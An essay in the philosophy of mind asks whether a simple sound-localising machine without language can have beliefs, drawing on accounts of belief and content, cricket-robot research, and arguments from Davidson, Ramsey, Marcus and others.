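# Can a machine without language have beliefs?

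## What philosophers mean by belief and content

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the state of taking something to be the case. Beliefs in this sense include religious and political convictions, but many are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe such things without thinking about them at the time. The philosophical use of the word also doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe so" often does in conversation.

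If anything has beliefs, adult humans do. Philosophers disagree about infants, animals and machines, and much of the disagreement is about what a state must do to count as a belief. On one account, which we can call the action-guidance view, an agent believes something whenever one of its internal states represents the world as being a certain way and guides its action accordingly, even if only an observer could put into words what the state represents. If this view is right, even a simple machine that uses two microphones to turn towards sounds could have beliefs. Evaluating the view requires a few distinctions, which are easiest to see in humans.

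### Attitude, content and vehicle

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who gets up and walks to the fridge. The everyday explanation is that Sydney believed there was beer in the fridge and wanted one. This explanation needs both the belief and the desire. Someone who had the same belief but didn't like beer would stay on the sofa, and someone who wanted a beer but thought the fridge was empty would go to the shop.

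Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge. What Sydney believes is the content of the belief, and believing is the attitude Sydney takes towards that content. Other people may take different attitudes towards the same content. Sydney's flatmate may hope that there is beer in the fridge, a guest may doubt it, and a parent may fear it. Sydney may also take the same attitude towards other contents, such as that the fridge is in the kitchen or that it is Friday. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes and report them with sentences of the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that gives the content.

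Philosophers distinguish both of these from the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. An ink note on the fridge door and a text message stored as a pattern of charges in a phone can carry the same content, that there is beer in the fridge. If somebody drinks the beer, the note becomes false although the ink has not changed, so we cannot find out whether a content is true by examining its vehicle alone.

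Jerry Fodor, the main developer of the view that thinking consists in operations on inner symbols, built this separation into his definition of the attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports that his definition matches each attitude with a relation, R, between a creature and the representations in its own head. A creature has the attitude towards a proposition P if and only if it stands in R to some representation, M, that means P.

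M, a physical item, is the vehicle, and its meaning that P is the content. The relation R determines the attitude, and Fodor understood R as the way the organism's processing uses the item. If an item meaning that there is beer in the fridge enters into Sydney's planning as a fact about the kitchen, Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge. If an item with the same meaning enters as a goal, Sydney wants there to be beer in the fridge.

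Fodor also thought that the vehicles of belief must be sentences in an inner "language of thought". His main reason was that thoughts recombine. Anyone who can think that the river is north of the mountain can also think that the mountain is north of the river, and sentences have reusable parts that would account for this. But maps have reusable parts too, and several philosophers have proposed that beliefs are more like maps. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from everything else changes at once, whereas if you rewrite one sentence, you must still work out the consequences for the others. With a sentence, you can state that there are some lakes to the east without giving their number, which is hard to do with a map. Grzankowski holds that even pictures have propositional content, and that they differ from sentences only as vehicles for that content.

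For a device without language the upshot is modest but useful. That an observer needs a sentence to state a content does not show that the vehicle is a sentence. In principle the vehicle could be a voltage. (Whether a voltage in a given device has any content is another matter, and a harder one.)

### What a proposition is

The P in "S A that P" stands for a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions by their role, as the things that different people can believe, doubt or hope in common, and that are true or false in the first instance. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and would have said so in Italian. An English speaker who believes it today believes the same thing, so the proposition cannot be Galileo's sentence or the particular event of his thinking it.

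Some philosophers think propositions are structured like sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* describes a proposition, on this view, as a complex thing whose parts are combined in roughly the same way as the words of the sentence that expresses it. On this view, the propositions that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts in a different order, which is why a person can believe one and not the other.

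On the main rival account, propositions have no parts. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the proposition that there is beer in the fridge is the set of all possible worlds in which there is beer in the fridge. This account is economical, but it doesn't distinguish between contents that are true in exactly the same worlds. Any figure with three angles has three sides, and the reverse, so "the figure is triangular" and "the figure is trilateral" express the same proposition. But a schoolchild who has not made the connection could surely believe one without the other.

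Other philosophers identify propositions with states of affairs, or ways for things to be, such as the beer's being in the fridge. In Mark Richard's version, a belief represents a proposition, and the proposition itself represents nothing. False beliefs pose an old puzzle for this view. If Sydney believes the beer is in the fridge but somebody has drunk it, there is no fact of the beer's being in the fridge for the belief to be about. G. E. Moore answered by allowing merely possible facts, so that a false belief is about a state of affairs that could have obtained but does not.

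No account of what propositions are has won general acceptance. David Lewis suspected that the idea of a proposition may be "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata", and Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys the theories and considers whether any single notion can fill all the roles philosophers have given it. When PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, polled philosophers in 2020, the options for propositions in its *Survey questions* were structured entities, sets, acts, simple entities and "nonexistent".

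Choosing a theory of content from this list does not settle whether a machine without language can have beliefs. If contents are sets of possible worlds, a state can have content just by separating the situations in which things are as it represents them from those in which they are not, which requires no grammar. If contents are structured like sentences, that structure still belongs first to what the state represents, and drawing any conclusion about the state itself takes a further argument, such as the one Fodor gave. Someone who thinks simple systems can have beliefs will also want to deny that a believer must grasp each part of a structured content separately.

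### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. Philosophers usually explain the difference between them with an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be word for word the same. If the detective's list, which is like a belief, doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list. If the shopper's list, which is like a desire, doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket.

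Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. Philosophers say that a belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that it should match the world and is false if it does not. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so it is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Suppose Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, and wants there to be, but opens it and finds a bare shelf. The belief was false, and Sydney ought to give it up. The desire was not a mistake, but it remains unsatisfied, and Sydney can try to satisfy it by going to the shop.

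Direction of fit distinguishes belief from desire, but not from every other attitude. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that there is beer in the fridge also treats the content as how things are, not as something to bring about, but doesn't necessarily believe it. The metaphor also needs explaining. Philosophers often say that beliefs "aim to track the world" while desires "aim to impose themselves onto the world", and Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote these phrases to argue against accounts built on them.

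The metaphor has at least two readings. On a causal reading, a belief is a state that tends to change when it fails to match the world. On a normative reading, a belief is a state that is defective when it fails to match, whether or not it then changes. Stubborn beliefs support the normative reading. If Sydney still believes there is beer in the fridge after looking at the bare shelf, the belief is at fault even though it hasn't changed. But the normative reading is harder to apply to a machine. Someone writes each of the two lists for a purpose, whereas a machine may contain only a circuit whose state varies with its surroundings. Anyone who thinks that state can be mistaken has to explain where the standard of correctness comes from.

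### Three accounts of believing

Philosophers give three main accounts of what it takes to have a belief, and the example of Sydney's beer can illustrate all three.

Representationalism about belief is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge because a representation in Sydney's head has that content and plays the role of a belief. It formed in response to evidence, perhaps the sight of a flatmate unloading the shopping. Sydney can combine it with other beliefs to infer that there is something to offer the guests, and together with a desire for beer it leads Sydney to walk to the kitchen. The representation stays stored while Sydney sleeps. Philosophers sometimes say it is in the "belief box", which is a label for the role, not a place in the brain. Representationalists disagree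 about the format of the representation and about how much the role includes.

According to dispositionalism, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, in characteristic ways, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or saying yes if a guest asks whether there is any. Early dispositionalists hoped to describe these dispositions purely in terms of outward behaviour, but what a belief disposes a person to do depends on what else the person believes and wants. A teetotaller may believe there is beer in the fridge and never go to get one. Recent versions accept this dependence and also include more kinds of disposition. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, includes dispositions to have certain thoughts and conscious experiences, so someone who believes there is beer in the fridge would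 be apt to feel surprise, as well as show it, on finding the shelf bare.

Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is being an agent whose behaviour is well explained by attributing beliefs to it. If we assume that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, wants some, and has a little good sense, we can expect Sydney to walk to the kitchen, which nobody could predict from the physics of Sydney's body. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and he holds that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in a pattern that the stance captures. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would then have beliefs. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, was thinking of how we interpret speakers, and he concluded that a creature without language has no beliefs.

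In Sydney's case the three accounts agree. They differ over cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where an alien called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is inside him. A dispositionalist can say straight away that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, because he behaves like someone who believes it. A representationalist may well guess the same, but the guess is about Rudolfo's insides and could turn out wrong. More generally, Schwitzgebel says that representationalists are committed to a certain inner architecture but leave largely open how far the stored contents guide behaviour, whereas dispositionalists treat that guidance as essential and leave the architecture open.

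Like representationalism, the action-guidance view requires an inner state with content. It also requires that state to guide what the agent does. In effect, it is a form of representationalism that requires the representation to do very little. A critic can grant that the device contains a representation that guides it and still object that a belief must do more.

Some marine bacteria come close to meeting this condition. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north lies partly downward, so bacteria that swim along the line of their magnets reach deep water, away from the surface oxygen that is toxic to them. Fred Dretske's theory of representation lets us say that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. He nevertheless denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, since they lack an integrated set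 of such systems and do not learn by association. He added that how rich the inner workings must be is a question of where to draw the boundary of a word, not a deep fact about what exists. Defenders of the action-guidance view would draw that boundary much lower. Many of their opponents think that more than a word is at stake in whether a wordless device has beliefs when an inner state that stands for something steers it.

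## A machine that turns towards sounds, and the argument that it believes

Nobody can point to the state of Sydney's brain that carries the belief about the beer. A simple machine is easier to study because we can list its parts and say what each one does. Suppose a small wheeled machine has a microphone on each side and turns towards sounds. Engineers have built robots much like it.

The two microphones stand d = 0.20 m apart. When somebody claps to the right of the machine, the sound reaches the right microphone first and has to travel a little further to reach the left one. If the person is at least a few metres away, the extra distance is very nearly d·sin θ, where θ is the angle between the direction of the clap and straight ahead. Sound travels through air at about c = 343 m/s, so the delay between the microphones is

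Δt = d·sin θ / c

The sound of a clap at 30° travels an extra 0.10 m, which takes about 0.29 ms. A clap from straight ahead produces no delay, and one from directly to the side produces the longest delay, 0.58 ms. Solving the formula for the angle gives θ = arcsin(c·Δt / d). Ordinary audio electronics can do this. At 48,000 samples a second, the 30° clap arrives 14 samples later on the left than on the right, and an error of one sample changes the calculated angle by a little over 2°.

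However, two microphones can't distinguish front from back. The sine of 150° equals the sine of 30°, so a clap from behind the machine on the right, at 150°, arrives with the same 0.29 ms delay as a clap at 30°.

### Four versions of the machine

In version 1, a circuit converts the delay directly into a voltage, which it adds to the left motor's supply and subtracts from the right motor's. A sound on the right therefore makes the left wheel run faster, and the machine turns right until the delay is zero. It never calculates an angle. If the sound continues, the machine will end up facing it, even if it started out facing away. If the sound stops, the voltage drops to zero and the machine rolls straight ahead, keeping no record of which side the sound was on.

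Version 2 calculates the angle and stores it. A clap lasts a fraction of a second. If the machine turns at 60° per second, it needs half a second to turn 30°, and does most of the turning in silence. To stop in the right place, it must reduce the stored angle by one degree for every degree it turns. After a quarter of a second its memory holds 15°, and after half a second it holds 0° and the wheels stop. If the clap really came from 150°, the machine will stop with the source still 120° to its right.

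Version 3 has a second internal state, which sets its current goal. If the goal is to approach sounds, a stored angle of 30° makes the machine turn 30° to the right and drive forward. If the goal is to flee, the same stored angle makes it turn 150° to the left and drive forward. If the goal is to film the source, the wheels stay still and a camera swivels 30° to the right.

Version 4 also has a map of the walls and uses the camera to look for likely sources of sound. Suppose somebody claps 40° to the left, behind a glass partition, and the first sound to reach the microphones is an echo, which they place at 30° to the right. But the map has an unbroken wall there, one metre away, and the camera detects a person on the left with their hands together. The machine rejects the microphone reading and sets off to the left. The 30° reading may still be in its memory, but it no longer controls the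 wheels.

### Robot crickets

Some real robots do surprisingly well with less than version 2 has. Female crickets find males by walking towards their song, and Barbara Webb and her colleagues built robots to test theories of how they do it. Webb and Reeve report in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* that the robot's microphones were 18 mm apart. At that distance, a sound at 30° reaches the far microphone only 26 millionths of a second after the near one, about a tenth of the delay in our machine.

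The robot copies the cricket's solution to this problem. In a cricket, tubes connect the ears, so each eardrum receives sound from both sides. In the robot, a circuit turns the difference in the sound's arrival time at the two microphones into a difference in loudness. It delays the signal from each microphone by 53 millionths of a second, a quarter of a cycle at the song's usual pitch, and subtracts it from the other microphone's signal. For a sound directly to the left, the left channel's two signals are half a cycle apart, so subtracting one from the other gives a strong output. The right channel's two signals are in step, so they cancel.

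Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe four simulated neurons that turn the robot towards a sound, with one input neuron and one motor neuron for each side. The input neuron on the louder side fires first, excites its own motor neuron and suppresses the connection on the other side, so it controls the turn. The connections also weaken quickly with use and recover only during gaps in the sound. A motor neuron usually needs several suitably spaced bursts of sound before it fires and the robot turns. When the team varied the interval between bursts from 18 to 82 ms, the robot tracked only songs with intervals between 26 and 58 ms, much as crickets do.

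This robot is closest to version 1, since it never calculates an angle. But the state of its connections depends on what it has just heard, so it retains a trace of the last few bursts during the silence between them. The distinction between a machine that stores nothing and one that stores something is less sharp in real circuits than in our example.

The robot also shows why it is risky to infer inner states from behaviour. When two loudspeakers played the same song, it reliably went to one of them, usually the louder one. When the team played a song from directly above and added a continuous tone from one side, it turned away from the tone, as crickets do. Biologists had taken this behaviour in crickets as a sign that they filter the song separately on each side and then compare the results. Webb and Harrison point out that the robot does no explicit filtering or comparing. The tone masks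 the song on the side nearer the tone, so the motor neuron on the other side fires. An observer might well have concluded that the robot was judging which side had the clearer song, although no part of it makes that judgement.

Similar behaviour also doesn't show that the cricket works like the robot. If crickets turned towards whichever side responded first, they should turn towards the sound that starts first when two loudspeakers play slightly out of step. Webb and Reeve report that crickets did not.

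Adding a second sense did not make the robot anything like version 4. Webb and Harrison fitted a visual reflex that corrects unintended turns, and at first added its output to the turning signal. Every turn towards the sound then made the scene swing across the robot's visual sensor, and the reflex turned the robot back. They solved this by making each turn towards the sound switch the reflex off. The robot had failed to reach the loudspeaker in two of 22 trials with hearing alone, apparently because of echoes, but it never failed with the reflex. Vision made its path steadier but carried no information about where the sound was, so it could not have overruled the microphones.

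Other robots do calculate a direction. Andersson (2004) describes a sound-seeking robot that calculates the horizontal angle of the source from the signals at its left and right microphones, which is the first step in version 2. Sound-seeking robots can also work outside a quiet laboratory. Reeve (2005) describes a cricket robot on wheel-legs for use outdoors. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Outdoor Phonotaxis*, a robot of this type reached the sound in more than half of its early trials, and in ten trials out of ten after changes to its steering settings.

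### The argument in four premises

We can state the action-guidance view as an argument about the machine. Let p be the proposition that the sound comes from 30° to the right.

1. An internal state of the machine represents that p.
2. This state guides the machine's action in a way that suits p's being so.
3. An observer can specify p, although the machine cannot.
4. Any state that meets these conditions is a belief.

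It follows that the machine believes the sound comes from 30° to the right. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first three premises describe the machine, and different versions of it satisfy them to different degrees. The fourth is a claim about belief in general.

**Premise 1** is easiest to accept for version 2. A quarter of a second after the clap the room is silent, but the machine is still turning right, and it would be turning left if the clap had come from the left. The difference lies in the number in its memory. That number depends on where the clap came from, and the designer had the machine store it for that reason. If we say that it represents the direction of the sound, we can explain why the machine stops where it does. (A theory of content must still explain why the number represents the sound's direction, and not, say, the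 delay between the microphones.)

Version 1 also has an internal state, the voltage that rises and falls with the delay. Someone who thinks that the bacteria's magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water could also say that this voltage represents the direction of the sound. But we can predict everything the machine does without calling the voltage a representation, because we need to know only that the difference between its wheel speeds is proportional to the delay.

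Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks that where one mechanism of this kind explains all the behaviour, an explanation in terms of thoughts and wants is false and should be replaced by the mechanistic one. His example is a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue, which we naturally explain by saying that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. If a single causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controlled the whole performance, he expects that we would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" By this test version 1 has no beliefs, and version 2 probably has none either, since its memory only delays the turn. His test concerns thoughts, not representation as such, so a defender of the argument could keep premise 1 for version 1 and treat the test as an objection to premise 4.

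According to **Premise 2**, the action must suit p's being so, and whether an action suits a situation depends on the goal. If the machine is supposed to approach the sound, turning 30° to the right and driving forward suits the sound's being there. If it is supposed to escape, the same action is among the worst it could take. In *Materialism, Then and Now (2020)*, Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the way beliefs and desires jointly produce action as the core of the mind. Versions 1 and 2 have no separate state that plays the role of a desire. Their designer wanted them to approach sounds and wired them accordingly.

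This makes it hard to say what the stored number in version 2 is. We could read it as a report that the sound is 30° to the right, like the detective's list, or as an instruction to turn 30° to the right, like the shopper's, and nothing the machine does favours either reading. Version 3 favours the report, because when its goal is to flee, the same number produces a turn of 150° to the left and so can't be an instruction to turn right. Version 2 meets premise 2 if we let the designer's purpose stand in for a goal, but version 3 is the first in which something inside the machine resembles a belief more than a desire.

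The word "guides" also needs qualifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people whose beliefs don't show in what they do, such as someone recently paralysed, or a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. If we jam the wheels of version 2 just after the clap, the stored 30° doesn't guide the machine, though it would if the wheels were free. The defender presumably still wants to count it as a belief, and so should say that a belief is a state that is ready to guide action, whether or not it does.

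But this causes trouble in version 4. After the echo, the overruled reading of 30° to the right would have guided the machine if the camera had been off. If that is enough for belief, the machine believes both that the sound comes from the right and that it comes from the left. It seems better to say that it has only the second belief, since that is the one it acts on when all its information is available. The defender then has to explain why jammed wheels leave a belief in place while a contrary signal from the camera removes it. One plausible answer is that the camera's signal changes what the machine treats as true, whereas the jam only stops the machine from acting on it. This answer already requires more of a belief than that it could guide action.

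Two examples of people support **Premise 3**. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne describes Bob, a baseball fielder who can't say where a ball will land but runs to the right place and catches it. Maya finds her way round Brussels by consulting a mental image of its streets, much of which she could not put into words. An observer with a tape measure could state where Bob's ball will land, and one with a street plan could describe many of the turnings Maya relies on. It would be odd to say that the information guiding Bob and Maya lacks definite content just because observers can state it better.

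If the four versions of the machine represent anything, they all meet this condition, because we can use the formula for the delay to write down an angle. The cases of Bob and Maya show that a person need not be able to articulate everything that guides them. But Bob and Maya can both speak, and both have concepts of balls, streets and places, so their cases don't settle whether something that can't articulate anything could have beliefs.

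The argument depends mostly on **Premise 4**. The main reason to accept it is that we attribute beliefs largely to explain what people do, and a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly seems to provide such an explanation. Marley-Payne supports a view of this kind with cases in which what people say doesn't match what they do. Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work will be closed. He tells anyone who asks that he'll take the long way round, then sets off on his old route without allowing extra time. Different states guide what he says and how he drives.

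Philosophers whom Marley-Payne calls intellectualists hold that Ben believes only what he says and consciously judges, which is that the bridge is closed. One of their reasons is that speech and conscious judgement respond to evidence in a way that habits do not. Marley-Payne answers that speech responds to evidence inconsistently. For example, a teenager called Sam changes what he says about the job market when his friends tell him it has become tougher, but not when his family do. Similarly, Bob's running responds to the sight of the ball, but his answers about where it will land do not. Marley-Payne therefore recommends an account of belief based on action.

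This is good evidence that speech is not the test of belief, but it does not quite establish premise 4, which covers *any* state that represents and guides. Marley-Payne says that some states that guide behaviour, such as reflexes, are clearly too crude to be beliefs. Version 1 looks very much like a reflex, while version 4 does not, because evidence from the camera can change how it responds to a sound. Someone could therefore accept Marley-Payne's cases and consistently hold that the state guiding version 4 is a belief but that version 1 has no beliefs.

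### Ramsey, Armstrong and Marcus

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave an early example of belief without language in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. He wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating them because of unpleasant experiences with them. He thought one might well hold that the chicken's actions amount to this belief because they are useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, any actions that are useful exactly when p is true "might be called a belief that p".

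On this account, even version 1 could believe that a sound comes from the right, as long as turning right is useful when, and only when, the sound is there. But we would have to say whom it is useful to. For the chicken the answer is clear, since the chicken itself gets ill if it makes a mistake. The machine's turns are useful to its owner, but not obviously to the machine itself.

The chicken gives the action-guidance view less support than one might expect. Ramsey says the mental side of its belief consists of parts of its behaviour. He doesn't mention a state inside the chicken that represents the caterpillars and causes it to avoid them, which premise 1 would require. He immediately sets this kind of belief aside, though he says he does not wish to belittle it, and turns to beliefs expressed in words, images or other symbols. For these he does describe something internal, namely words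 that the thinker may only imagine, together with a feeling of belief. He says these beliefs matter because of their causes and, above all, their effects, and adds that no single action always follows from believing a given thing. The action-guidance view combines the internal element of this second account with the absence of language in the first. Ramsey does not propose this combination in discussing either kind of belief.

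Ramsey also called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, quotes the phrase and applies it to beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images, rather than to habits like the chicken's. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who held that mental states are states of the brain, later took up the idea of beliefs as maps that guide us. The map fits the action-guidance view better than the chicken does, because a map represents something and a traveller can consult it.

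But people can use the same map to go to different places. One person can use a street plan to get to the station, and another can use it to get away from there. Version 1 has nothing it can use for different purposes in this way. Godfrey-Smith, discussing Armstrong, treats perception and the will as the two edges of the mind, with belief and desire interacting between them. Version 1 consists of just the edges, joined together. Version 3 has at least a very small map, a single direction that it can use for three purposes. If the action-guidance view is attractive because of the comparison with maps, the comparison supports the view for versions 3 and 4 much more than for version 1.

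Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician and philosopher, came closest to making action the essence of belief. According to *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (Richard, 2013), she held that to believe a state of affairs obtains is to be disposed to act in ways that would suit its obtaining, given one's circumstances, wants and needs. Marcus thought that animals and children who can't yet speak have beliefs, and saw no reason to think these beliefs take the form of inner sentences. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1991), she criticised R. B. Braithwaite's earlier dispositional account because it required the believer to entertain a proposition and so excluded creatures without language.

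Marcus therefore supports premise 4 in spirit, but she doesn't need premise 1. As Richard explains her account, a dog's belief that its bone is on the mat is a disposition to act in certain ways, and apparently need not involve a representation. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals (2013)* goes further, saying that she regarded "internal representation-centered" views of belief as inadequate, though less explicitly than some others did. Richard sees some merit in explaining belief through dispositions to behave, but he thinks it is a mistake to simply define belief in terms of them, as Marcus once proposed.

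Marcus's account would sort the four versions differently. It depends on whether the machine has anything that deserves to be called a want or a need, because her definition relies on these to determine which behaviour is appropriate. Storing a number makes no difference, since version 1 is disposed to turn right while a sound is playing on the right, just as version 2 is, and version 2's memory only makes the disposition last longer. In a note to her 1991 paper, she considers a computer that contains a contradiction and so affirms every sentence it can form. She says it raises no problem of coherence in her sense so long as its outputs guide no further action. The sound-turning machine does act, but if its goals are only its designer's, someone who accepts Marcus's definition can still deny that it believes anything.

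## Whether belief requires language or concepts

According to premise 3, an observer can state what the machine's internal state represents, but the machine cannot. This combination seemed harmless in the examples of Bob the fielder and Maya in Brussels, but Bob and Maya can both talk. Some philosophers think that a creature without language has no beliefs. Others don't require language, but think that a believer must have the concepts we use to state its belief. On this view, nothing could believe that a sound comes from the right without having a concept of sound. If either group is correct, premise 4 is false, because a state of a machine without language could represent a sound's direction and steer the wheels accordingly without being a belief.

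### Davidson's argument

Davidson's denial that creatures without language have beliefs is puzzling at first. He was an interpretationist, and a dog that runs to its bowl when somebody opens a tin seems to be an agent whose behaviour we can explain well by attributing beliefs to it. Nor would he have denied beliefs to a person who simply kept silent. He therefore needs a separate reason for giving language a special role. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main reason from two of his essays, "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals", as an argument in three steps:

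1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that anything with propositional attitudes has language. Step 1 is fairly uncontroversial, since it is hard to see how a creature could hope for or fear anything if it had no beliefs.

Step 2 is more surprising, because it implies that Sydney can't believe there is beer in the fridge without understanding what a belief is. Davidson thought that a believer must have some idea of objective truth, meaning the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. He supported step 3 by arguing that we acquire this idea by talking with other people about things that we and they both respond to, a process he called triangulation. Roskies makes two objections. The first is that creatures could attend to an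 object together, or communicate about it, without speech. The second is that a person has to recognise somebody else as part of the external world before comparing views with them, so the comparison can't be the origin of the idea of an external world.

### What it takes to have the concept of belief

Roskies considers three things Davidson could have meant by "the concept of belief" and argues that, on each of them, either step 2 or step 3 is false.

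On the most demanding reading, which Roskies calls robust, having the concept of belief means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. In one test of this, a child watches a puppet put a toy in a box and leave. Somebody then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. According to most developmental psychologists, children don't pass such tests until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. If they do, step 2 is false. Some psychologists reply that the usual tests demand too much language and self-control. Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants seemed to understand false beliefs when the test involved no talking. If they do understand them, step 3 is false, since infants of that age have very little language.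 Roskies accepts that the infant finding could turn out to be wrong, but the two- and three-year-olds would then still be evidence against step 2.

On the least demanding reading, which Roskies calls deflationary, having the concept of belief requires only a grasp that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. She thinks Davidson probably meant this, because he proposed surprise as a test and held that only a creature with the concept of belief could be surprised. When Sydney opens the fridge and is surprised to find a bare shelf, Sydney seems to recognise that an earlier belief was false.

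This is a generous test, because a creature can show surprise without saying anything. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while infants as young as five months watched, then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either two toys or only one, and they looked longer when there was only one. Similar experiments with other small numbers suggested that infants can add and subtract up to about three objects more than a year before they develop language. Other researchers have found that nonhuman primates also look longer at unexpected outcomes, so Davidson can't easily reply that the infants are surprised only because they have an immature capacity for language.

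How damaging this is to Davidson depends on what surprise involves. Roskies argues that the infant must represent what is behind the screen, register that the scene doesn't match, and trust its eyes over its representation. She takes this to be, in essence, recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world. But registering a mismatch is different from thinking of one's earlier state as a mistaken belief. Version 4 of our machine registers a mismatch when its microphones place a sound where its map has a wall, and it then relies on the map and camera. Hardly anyone would say that it understands that beliefs can be false. If comparing and correcting are enough for the concept of belief, version 4 has the concept too. If not, the looking-time experiments don't refute step 3. Davidson would then have to explain why an infant that expects two toys, and reacts when there is only one, needs some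 further understanding before it can believe anything.

On the intermediate reading, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute states that represent things to oneself and others. Roskies cites an experiment by Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking animals approached food in the presence of a dominant male only when he could not see it. (She calls the animals rhesus monkeys, but they are chimpanzees in the study's title.) This suggests that animals can keep track of what others have seen. She finds no compelling evidence that they attribute *beliefs* to one another, and admits that the evidence is weakest on this point. Her main reply is that Davidson never shows why a believer should need this ability. Presumably, a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

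Roskies suspects that Davidson's argument is persuasive because readers slip from one meaning of "concept of belief" to another. Step 2 is most plausible if the concept is just a sense that things may not be as they seem, and step 3 is most plausible if it is the understanding that children have at age four. If the meaning changes between the steps, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Evidence that infants or chimpanzees have the concept of belief without language counts against step 3. But a machine without language presumably lacks that concept too, so step 2 would still rule it out. Arguing that the machine could have beliefs therefore requires an example of a believer with no concept of belief. The best examples in Roskies's discussion are the two- and three-year-olds, who can talk.

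Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, a commentary on Roskies's essay, suggests that philosophers overrate language because we often experience our thoughts as inner speech and so assume that thinking consists of sentences. Introspection, however, tells us little about the processes that produce thoughts. We also don't always go by people's words when we interpret them. If a neighbour says he is saving for a holiday but the next day walks into the casino where he usually loses, we judge his motives by what he does. Pompe-Alama recommends studying the brain mechanisms behind thinking instead.

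In her reply, Roskies agrees that human thought is probably not fundamentally linguistic, but she argues that Davidson's argument rests on his theory of interpretation, not on inner speech. She also doubts that brain imaging could settle the question. If the brain's language areas were active whenever people thought, inner speech might still be only a by-product of thought. If the scanner detected no activity there, it might not have been sensitive enough.

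### What exactly does the dog believe?

Another argument starts from the difficulty of saying what an animal believes. It goes back to an example of Norman Malcolm's, retold in Hutto's *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013). A dog chases a cat, which leaps into a tree. The dog circles the tree, barking, and keeps barking after the cat slips away unseen. We naturally say the dog believes there is a cat up the tree. But suppose it had chased a squirrel. Would it believe there was a squirrel up the tree, or take the squirrel for a cat, or just believe that something worth chasing was up there? Hutto sees no principled way to choose among these descriptions of the dog's belief.

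Davidson used a similar example of a dog and a cat. As Roskies reports it, the cat runs up a maple, and nothing entitles us to say that the dog thinks of the tree as a maple and not just as a tree. Davidson concluded that the dog has no thought with a definite content, and therefore no propositional attitude, such as a belief.

Stephen Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) explains why it is difficult to say what an animal believes. When we say what somebody believes, we rely on their sharing many of our other beliefs about the same things. A person who believes there is a bone in the garden normally also believes that bones come from animals and that skeletons are made of them. A dog has few such beliefs, so our word "bone" probably doesn't accurately describe what the dog takes to be in the garden. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, list Stich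 with Davidson among those who argue that animals have no beliefs because they lack language, and reject these arguments. Our being unable to report a belief accurately doesn't show that there is no belief. A small child who says that the moon is following the car shares very few of our beliefs about the moon, but we don't conclude that the child believes nothing about it.

Roskies finds a simpler fault in Davidson's version. Davidson argues that propositional attitudes require language because both they and sentences have definite contents. This would follow only if nothing but language could have definite content, which he doesn't show. Roskies also questions whether all human beliefs have definite contents. Even if they do, and only something like a language could supply those contents, that language might be an inner one of the kind Fodor proposed, which an animal could have without being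 able to speak.

According to Hutto, Peter Carruthers thinks that our having to describe animal thoughts in human terms is "our problem not theirs". Carruthers is willing to credit a honeybee with the thought that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. He thinks this thought really consists of concepts, including some measure of distance and some way of using the sun to tell direction.

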